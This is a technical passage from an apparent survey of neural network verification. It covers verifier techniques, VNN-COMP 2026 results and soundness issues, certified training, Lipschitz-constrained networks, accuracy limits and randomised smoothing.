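NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, borrows conflict-driven clause learning from logic solvers. If it finds that no counterexample can have neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, it records that combination as a conflict. Whenever it later reaches a case with neuron 3 on, it can set neuron 7 to on without calculating any bounds. Elsaleh and colleagues use a logic solver in the same way when they carry conflicts from one query to the next.

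### Clipping away inputs that are already safe

A bound too loose to settle a whole case may still settle part of it. Linear relaxation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2 for the small network, which proves y < 2.5 wherever x₁ is below 0.5. The verifier can discard those inputs and consider only x₁ from 0.5 to 1.

Both sums entering the ReLUs now range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper lines are therefore tighter, and the same calculation gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8. This is at most 2.4, so the verifier has shown, without splitting any neurons, that the property holds. In effect, it has split the inputs at x₁ = 0.5 and found that one side needs no further work.

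*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added this technique to α,β-CROWN. Verifiers usually calculate the bounds on hidden neurons only once, because recalculating them for every case takes too long. Clip-and-Verify updates them in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input and re-evaluates the existing linear bounds over the smaller ranges. Complete clipping uses the linear constraints directly to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, which is slower but more precise. The table shows the effect of complete clipping on three benchmarks.

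| Benchmark | Cases before | Cases after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural network controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 seconds | 84 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 seconds | 169 seconds |
| Networks used in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 seconds | 2,846 seconds |

On the first benchmark, the number of cases fell by 96 per cent but the time by only 27 per cent, because each case took longer. On the third, complete clipping made the verifier slower overall, but relaxed clipping reduced the time to 1,166 seconds. The number of properties proved hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, rising by one on ACAS Xu.

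The gain was larger on some harder problems. α,β-CROWN could not prove the stability of a simulated four-rotor drone within three days. With complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, though it still had to examine 1.1 billion cases.

For image classifiers, the verifier splits neurons instead of inputs. On a benchmark of 200 robustness properties for images with 100 possible labels, β-CROWN proved 119, BICCOS proved 121, and BICCOS with clipping proved 131. At most 168 of the properties could be true, so clipping closed about a fifth of the gap between BICCOS's total and that upper bound.

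### Verifying a network in parts

Clipping reduces the number of cases, but a large network can fill a graphics processor's memory before the search gets far. CoVeNN, the tool presented in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025), divides a network into consecutive parts and uses an existing verifier to check them one at a time.

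Suppose a network has two parts. If the verifier proves that the first part's outputs always stay within certain ranges, it can assume those ranges when it checks the second part. Together, the two proofs cover the whole network. It is hard to find ranges that contain every output the first part can produce but are still narrow enough for the second proof to succeed.

CoVeNN starts with ranges from a quick bounding method, which are true but often too wide. It also runs the first part on sample inputs, which gives ranges that are probably too narrow. It then guesses something in between and asks the verifier to prove it. Duong and colleagues give an example with two values passing between the parts:

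| Step | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Range seen in samples | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Guess | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Range the verifier can prove | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

The guess is wrong or too hard to prove, but the failed attempt still produces valid ranges that are tighter than the quick bounds. In the example, these ranges are tight enough for the verifier to prove the property of the second part. If they were not, CoVeNN could repeat the process.

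Duong and colleagues tested the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, using a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Both ran out of memory on networks with more than nine blocks of layers, while CoVeNN could handle 36. Of 140 properties across seven networks, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many as the leading verifiers.

CoVeNN does not guarantee that the bounds will converge. It returns only "proved" or "unknown", and more time does not always help, because ranges cannot describe how the values passed between the parts depend on each other. If CoVeNN cut the small network after the hidden layer, for example, the best possible ranges for h₁ and h₂ would both be 0 to 2. The second part would then give an upper bound of 4 for y, and no amount of refinement could prove that y is below 2.5.

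## The sizes of network that verifiers can handle

Researchers who present a new verifier usually choose the networks they test it on. The yearly VNN-COMP competition is a better measure of what verifiers can handle, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems under the same limits. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools from 11 teams took part in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before, and settled 94 per cent of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373).

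### The rules

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, and the time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The limit is 20 seconds per problem in the largest benchmark, which has 1,080 problems, and about an hour per problem in a benchmark with only six.

Teams choose one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of its own memory.

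A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then express each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so that every benchmark counts equally. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344, Vibecheck 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726.

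The time limits, machines and points were the same in 2025, when seven tools completed the competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the main track had 16 benchmarks that year and the extended track had nine. The extended track is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants vote to include. One table in the 2026 report also marks nine benchmarks as extended, but another lists seven of those nine in the main track. The marks are probably left over from 2025. If so, the benchmarks that have since moved to the main track include VGG16, the vision transformers and the object detector, which suggests that more teams now expect their tools to handle such networks.

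### Why 94 per cent is not a success rate for real networks

The participants choose the benchmarks for the main track, and the people who propose them often simplify the networks first. The benchmark on computer systems, for example, uses a single larger network instead of the original tree of small ones because verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between branches. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Teams may also adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark, but the organisers want to reduce this tuning.

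Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems and 91 per cent of the others.

A property counts as "settled" whether the verifier proves it or finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, or 59 per cent of the total, and found counterexamples to 1,182. A counterexample is useful to a developer, but it shows that the network lacks the guarantee.

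The way some problems were chosen made the competition harder than everyday use. For three of the image benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a quick run of CROWN could prove robust. Another benchmark deliberately includes 18 problems on which α,β-CROWN had previously run out of time. A verifier would probably do better on images picked at random from the same collections. But many of the problems are easy by current standards. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple settled 46 per cent of all the problems by trying an attack and then α-CROWN, without splitting into cases.

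α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 problems. Of these, 200 involved image classifiers and six involved an object detector, the kinds of network that robots use for perception.

### Results for the larger networks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten benchmarks, including those with the largest networks and the largest inputs. The Collins Aerospace network was in the extended track.

| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Input values that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
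|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, 100 labels | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
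| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | Not clear | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

VGG16 is the best evidence against the claim that verifiers cannot handle large networks. Rahman and colleagues had networks with millions of parameters in mind, and VGG16 has 138 million. The 18 properties tested on it allow changes ranging from a single pixel of a photograph to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved most of them in less than half a minute each, but three took about 18 minutes each, close to the average limit of 20 minutes. These three are probably the ones in which the most values change. Vibecheck proved one of them, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. A full set of linear coefficients for one VGG16 layer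 would need about ten times the graphics processor's memory, so α,β-CROWN must have avoided storing them all there at once.

This result is narrower than one would expect from the parameter count. Each proof covers changes to one photograph, and the benchmark's description does not give the size of those changes. Eighteen properties are also too few to show how often a proof would succeed on a new photograph.

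The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, from a widely used family of detectors. α,β-CROWN's developers replaced its backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, which gives it 8,112 input values. The overview table in the competition report lists 1 to 308 inputs and up to 37 million parameters for this detector, but these figures seem to belong to the benchmark on computer systems.

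The detector divides each image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 845 in all. A property holds if, after any permitted change to the image, at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, most of them in about two seconds. As described, the property can hold even if the detector also reports objects that are not there, so a driverless car could still brake for a nonexistent pedestrian.

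The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. They classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories with about 60 per cent accuracy. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to verify. Each pixel value can change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN still could not settle 77 of the 200 properties in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

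No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers or the Collins Aerospace network. The traffic sign classifiers' weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, and the best classifier labels 96 per cent of German signs correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and could not settle the rest.

The Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million input values, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. Finding a counterexample only requires running the network on well-chosen inputs, so these results show that attacks work on inputs of this size but provide no evidence that proofs would.

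### What makes a network hard to verify

The results fit better with difficulty that depends on the number of inputs that can vary, the number of unstable neurons, and the operations that the network uses than with difficulty that depends on the number of parameters. The vision transformers have the fewest parameters in the table, but they were not the easiest to verify.

The image generators show that a verifier can handle a large network when it has few inputs. In this benchmark, one network draws the view from a car with another vehicle a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network, which has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. It checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. α,β-CROWN settled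 20 of the 21 problems, because a verifier can divide the ranges of five inputs into small pieces and get tight bounds on each piece.

The two-level lattice networks have only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 problems. Their parameter counts are also misleading because most of the weights are zero.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University contributed a benchmark, Relusplitter, that shows the effect of unstable neurons directly. They take an existing network and rewrite it so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always on and returns z, so it adds no cases. The following expression also equals z:

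2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

But both of these ReLUs are unstable, because z can be above or below 2. A verifier that encloses each one separately might get an upper bound of z/2 + 3/2, which allows a value of 2 when z is 1. The network still behaves the same way, but the bounds are looser and the verifier may have to split more neurons.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in this benchmark, which includes the original networks as well as the rewritten ones. PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52. This fits the times that Tjeng and colleagues measured, which depended more on unstable neurons than on size.

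The number of unstable neurons may also explain why VGG16 was manageable, since even in a large network, a small enough change to an image leaves almost every ReLU in the same state. A claim that a verifier can handle a network therefore means little unless it specifies the size of the change.

A network's operations also affect how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the problems about the residual networks with 100 labels but 62 per cent of those about the vision transformers, even though the residual networks take images of the same size and have up to 50 times as many parameters. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the proposers selected the images differently, but a likely reason for the gap is that attention layers are hard to bound tightly.

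NP-completeness explains less of the pattern. One benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas converted into networks using gadgets based on those of Katz and colleagues. Four tools settled all 100 problems, which have 2 to 100 variables, so these formulas were evidently not among the hardest.

### How far this is from a robot's camera

A full high-definition colour frame, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, has 6.2 million values, more than 760 times as many as an image in the YOLO benchmark. Shrinking the frame to 640 by 640 pixels would still leave about 150 times as many. The Collins Aerospace network is the only one in the competition with inputs of that size, and there are no proofs for it.

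The gap is even larger for transformers. In the competition, the largest transformer for which every pixel of an image could change has 76,000 parameters, while some of the language models that Ladner and Althoff analysed one layer at a time have over a billion. This supports the view of Corsi and colleagues that the foundation models in some robots are far too large to verify.

The properties also cover very small sets of images. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot would need a new proof for every image it receives, so at 30 frames a second, even the two-second proofs for the small detector would be 60 times too slow.

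Joining an image generator to the network can reduce the number of inputs. Another benchmark does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Two inputs give the aircraft's position and heading, and two more represent changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover a continuous range of positions, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know than robustness around one photograph. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, and someone would have to show separately that these match what the real camera will record.

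### Wrong answers

A verifier is useful for safety only if its proofs are correct. The organisers' counts of wrong answers in the main track vary enormously:

| Tool | Penalised answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v | 0 |

The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT got 86 of its 94 on safeNLP, where it lost more points than it earned.

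A low count of wrong answers does not prove that a tool is reliable either, because the correct answer to most problems is unknown and the organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says that these reports are unsound, but the organisers credited it with 204 correct proofs in the main track because nobody had refuted them. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score when more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right, and also when wrong guesses go undetected.

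ACT's results on the vision transformers deserve particular caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, usually in little more than a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but these results are not enough to establish that, because the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also proved only one of the 50 true properties in the 3-SAT benchmark and received penalties on two others.

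SoundnessBench, another benchmark from α,β-CROWN's developers, addresses this weakness. Some of its problems were deliberately built around counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so a tool that wrongly reports a proof is more likely to be caught. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 60 problems. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, on a problem that no other tool settled. Since no other tool had a counterexample that could expose a false proof, α,β-CROWN probably submitted an invalid counterexample.

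Rounding errors are harder to rule out. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance on a counterexample's inputs as well as its outputs, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they required the inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. They still check the outputs by running the network on one version of one program, and they acknowledge that using another program might change the verdict in borderline cases. PyRAT's developers promise soundness under rounding only when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, not a graphics processor.

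Another approach is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 C programs for testing tools that do this, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. The researchers established the correct verdict for each program in advance, for example by constructing the program to have it or by testing every input. Each program is a self-contained C file, so verifiers that compete on conventional software can be tested on it too.

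### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second in both tracks, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and proposed several of the benchmarks, including VGG16.

Vibecheck combines established techniques, such as zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its creators say may be new. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN settled six more problems than Vibecheck but scored lower because of its penalty.

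Vibecheck outperformed tools that research groups had developed for years, so building a strong verifier no longer takes a specialist team years of programming. But it did not much extend the range of networks that can be verified. It failed on two of the VGG16 properties and 89 of the vision transformer properties, and it found no proofs for the traffic signs either. Faster programming helps researchers combine and tune known methods, but it does not by itself tighten the bounds those methods can give.

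### Proofs that another program can check

Few people will read all of a verifier's code, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A verifier could instead output its reasoning for a much simpler program to check. Tools in the competition currently submit no evidence for the proofs they report.

For the small network with two inputs, the evidence could be a list of the four combinations of on and off neurons, with a short calculation for each. When both neurons are on, y equals 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts the assumption that y is at least 2.5. A checker would confirm that the list includes every combination and that each calculation leads to a contradiction. It could use exact fractions to avoid the rounding problem, and it would not need information about how the verifier found the proof.

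Requiring proofs is difficult because the evidence grows with the number of cases. α,β-CROWN examined 1.1 billion cases to prove the stability of a simulated drone, and a checker would have to go through a record of every final case. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

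## Training networks so that they can be verified

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing the network instead of the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues tested two digit classifiers of identical design, and the one trained to make proofs easy was much faster to verify.

Certified training produces networks that can be verified by rewarding good provable bounds. Another approach is to build the network from layers that limit how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Both approaches have so far made networks less accurate on ordinary images.

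### Training on the worst case

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds that of wrong label i, and the sum covers all the wrong labels. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large.

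Training for robustness would ideally reduce the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause, but calculating that loss exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training attacks the image and uses the loss on the altered version, which may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound obtained by bound propagation, so its loss may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

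Suppose there is only one wrong label. The margin is 2 on the original image and 0.5 on the worst altered image that an attack finds, while interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −1 on every allowed altered image. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, and the true worst-case loss is between the last two.

Reducing the highest of these losses changes the weights in ways that tighten the bounds. In the small network with two inputs, suppose training can adjust a weight w on x₂:

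h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂)

The true maximum of y is 2 for any w from 0 to 1, but interval bounds give 2 + 2w. In the original network w is 1, so the bound is 4. Training the network to reduce the bound would lower w, and once w is below 0.25, interval bounds are enough to prove that y < 2.5. But lowering w also makes the network respond less to x₂, which makes it less accurate if the right answer depends on x₂.

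*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reported an early test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The test let each pixel value change by up to 2/255 of its range. An ordinarily trained network classified 83.3 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 12.8 per cent under attack. A network trained on interval bounds classified 70.2 per cent of the unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 50 per cent.

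### Why the loosest bounds train best

Interval bounds are looser than linear ones, yet networks trained on them have consistently done better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter methods can make the loss jump, which makes it harder to reduce. For example, CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of a neuron's lower line to either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope from one to the other.

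The other explanation is that interval training produces networks for which intervals are no longer loose. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured this on a small CIFAR-10 network, on a scale where 1 means that layer-by-layer intervals are as tight as intervals can be. Training for large radii raised the score to 0.98, but it severely reduced standard accuracy and also reduced certified accuracy at small radii.

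Newer methods therefore put less pressure on the bounds. SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), first attacks the image, then calculates interval bounds over a small box around the altered image instead of over every permitted change. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 62.8 per cent and a standard accuracy of 79.2 per cent. CROWN-IBP, an earlier method that combines interval and linear bounds, had reached 54.0 and 71.5 per cent. MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

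loss = α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

With α = 0.1, the example with one wrong label has a loss of 0.56. Neither method's loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. The soundness of the final guarantee does not depend on this loss, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

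*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, based on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 categories and larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

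| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

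In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, so verification is still a bottleneck even for networks trained to make it easy. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it could be more robust. If the property held in every check that timed out, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the narrower one.

The competition used 60 of these checks, chosen to include many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck settled 33.

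The loss in standard accuracy varies with the radius. *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of certified training methods, reports 47.96 per cent for ordinary training on TinyImageNet, about seven points above the CNN-7 in the table. The loss is far greater on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified training gives a standard accuracy of 57 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent for the best ordinary networks of any design.

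Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method automatically over 300 training runs per benchmark. At 8/255, the 2018 method of plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 35.35 per cent, and MTL-IBP reached 35.27 per cent with slightly better standard accuracy. Tuning helped more on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.67 per cent, higher than either network in the competition.

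Kaulen and colleagues also warn that published figures in this field are too high. Researchers commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. When the team chose settings using separate images, the results were almost always worse.

### Networks that limit how fast their scores change

A network with a known Lipschitz constant does not need a separate verifier for local robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a network. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1. For L2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

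In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is usually far too high to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double the length of some vector, the product is about a million, even if no change to an image doubles at every layer. Developers therefore limit each layer's constant to 1, often by making its matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the product is less likely to be a large overestimate.

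The small network shows why this helps. Its first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so that layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The output layer's constant is also √2, and the product of the two, 2, is the network's true constant. Since y is 0 when both inputs are 0, and every permitted input is within √2 of that point, y is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. This is slightly tighter than the limit of 3 from linear relaxation, but still too loose to prove that y < 2.5.

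Developers can keep the matrices orthogonal during training in three ways:

- They can add a penalty to the loss that grows as a matrix moves away from being orthogonal. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the limit is not strict.
- They can let training adjust an unconstrained matrix A and calculate the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(A − Aᵀ).
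- They can start with an orthogonal matrix and make every training step a small rotation.

For a network whose scores have a constant of L, the guaranteed L2 radius around an image is:

radius = margin / (L√2)

The formula includes √2 because one score can fall while another rises. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.35 can alter the answer. The calculation needs only one run of the network, so a robot could do it for every camera frame. The constant L is a design-time guarantee that covers every possible input, including images nobody has collected. But like any robustness proof, it does not show that an answer is right.

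A small constant is no use if the margins are tiny, so the training loss also has to reward large margins. *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing them. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not help, because the margin and the constant would both grow tenfold, so any benefit from relaxing the limit must come from how the network learns.

Standard attention layers, which transformers depend on, have no finite Lipschitz constant. They multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so their output can change faster and faster as the input grows. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

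*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached a very large scale by avoiding both attention and convolutions. The network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values sideways, up or down, which cannot stretch the distance between two inputs. Training adjusts its matrices with small rotations, which keep them orthogonal. These rotations are approximated to save time, and the accumulated error is corrected after each pass through the training data. The table shows the network's results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

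| Network | Parameters | L2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has more than ten times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition, so its certificates show that some design-time guarantees do scale with network size. But the radius of 36/255 is very small for a large image. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. A radius of 1 allows only about two thirds of a grey level. LipNeXt is also less accurate than the best unconstrained networks, which classify about 90 per cent of ImageNet photographs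 correctly.

Other Lipschitz networks are designed for perturbations that change each pixel value by no more than a set limit. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, one of these networks, has a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, well above the networks trained on interval bounds, but does worse than SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3 to label every pixel in an image, a task closer to robotics.

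### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one category. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but might show the back of a dog. A robust classifier must give the same answer for every input in a neighbourhood, which in effect increases the overlap between categories.

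For example, suppose a classifier has a single input, and values from 0 to 1 belong to category A and values from 1 to 2 to category B, all equally likely. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right. If its answers must also stay correct when the input changes by up to 0.1, it fails for everything between 0.9 and 1.1, so its robust accuracy is 90 per cent, and no other classifier can do better. But if category B started at 1.3, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and withstand all such changes, so the argument depends on how close together the categories are.

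Zhang and Sun calculated that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49 per cent. The record at the time was 62.84 per cent, which SABR had achieved at 2/255. The best network in the 2026 benchmark reached 66.04 per cent, still below this ceiling. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the ceiling depends on an estimate from data. It also seems low, because people have no trouble recognising a photograph after its pixels change by two grey levels.

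Results from Melis and colleagues suggest that much of the loss comes from the proof methods. They trained networks of the same design both adversarially and with their own certified method, which combines interval bounds with lessons from the adversarially trained network.

| Data set and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
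| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds per image. In each pair of rows, the adversarially trained network is more accurate and withstands attacks better. If Zhang and Sun's ceiling applies at 2/255, the attacks on the first network must have missed adversarial examples for about 5 per cent of the images. This is possible because attacks do miss some, but if these attacks did not miss that many, the ceiling is too low.

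Small models and too little data also explain part of the loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide, which raised its standard accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet categories from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Adding layers helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising beyond 64 layers.

On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, enlarging the network raised standard accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the largest radius tested. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images. Adding artificially generated images raised the larger network's standard accuracy from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent and its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters again raised these to 92.7 and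 81.7 per cent.

Both kinds of accuracy can still rise together, so today's networks have not reached the point where improving one must lower the other. Some loss of accuracy may still be unavoidable, especially at large radii, but a weaker guarantee would reduce it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that if a classifier is allowed to fail on a small share of the altered images, Bayes error limits its robust accuracy only as much as it would for a much smaller neighbourhood.

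## Statistical guarantees from random sampling

Sampling methods run the network many times and count its answers, without relying on the details of its weights and layers as verifiers and certified training do. The total computation is the number of runs multiplied by the computation per run, so it grows in proportion to the network's running time instead of exponentially. But every guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

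### Randomised smoothing

The best-known sampling method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g with provable robustness. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to it and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

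The noise in each input value is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change to x with an L2 size below R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

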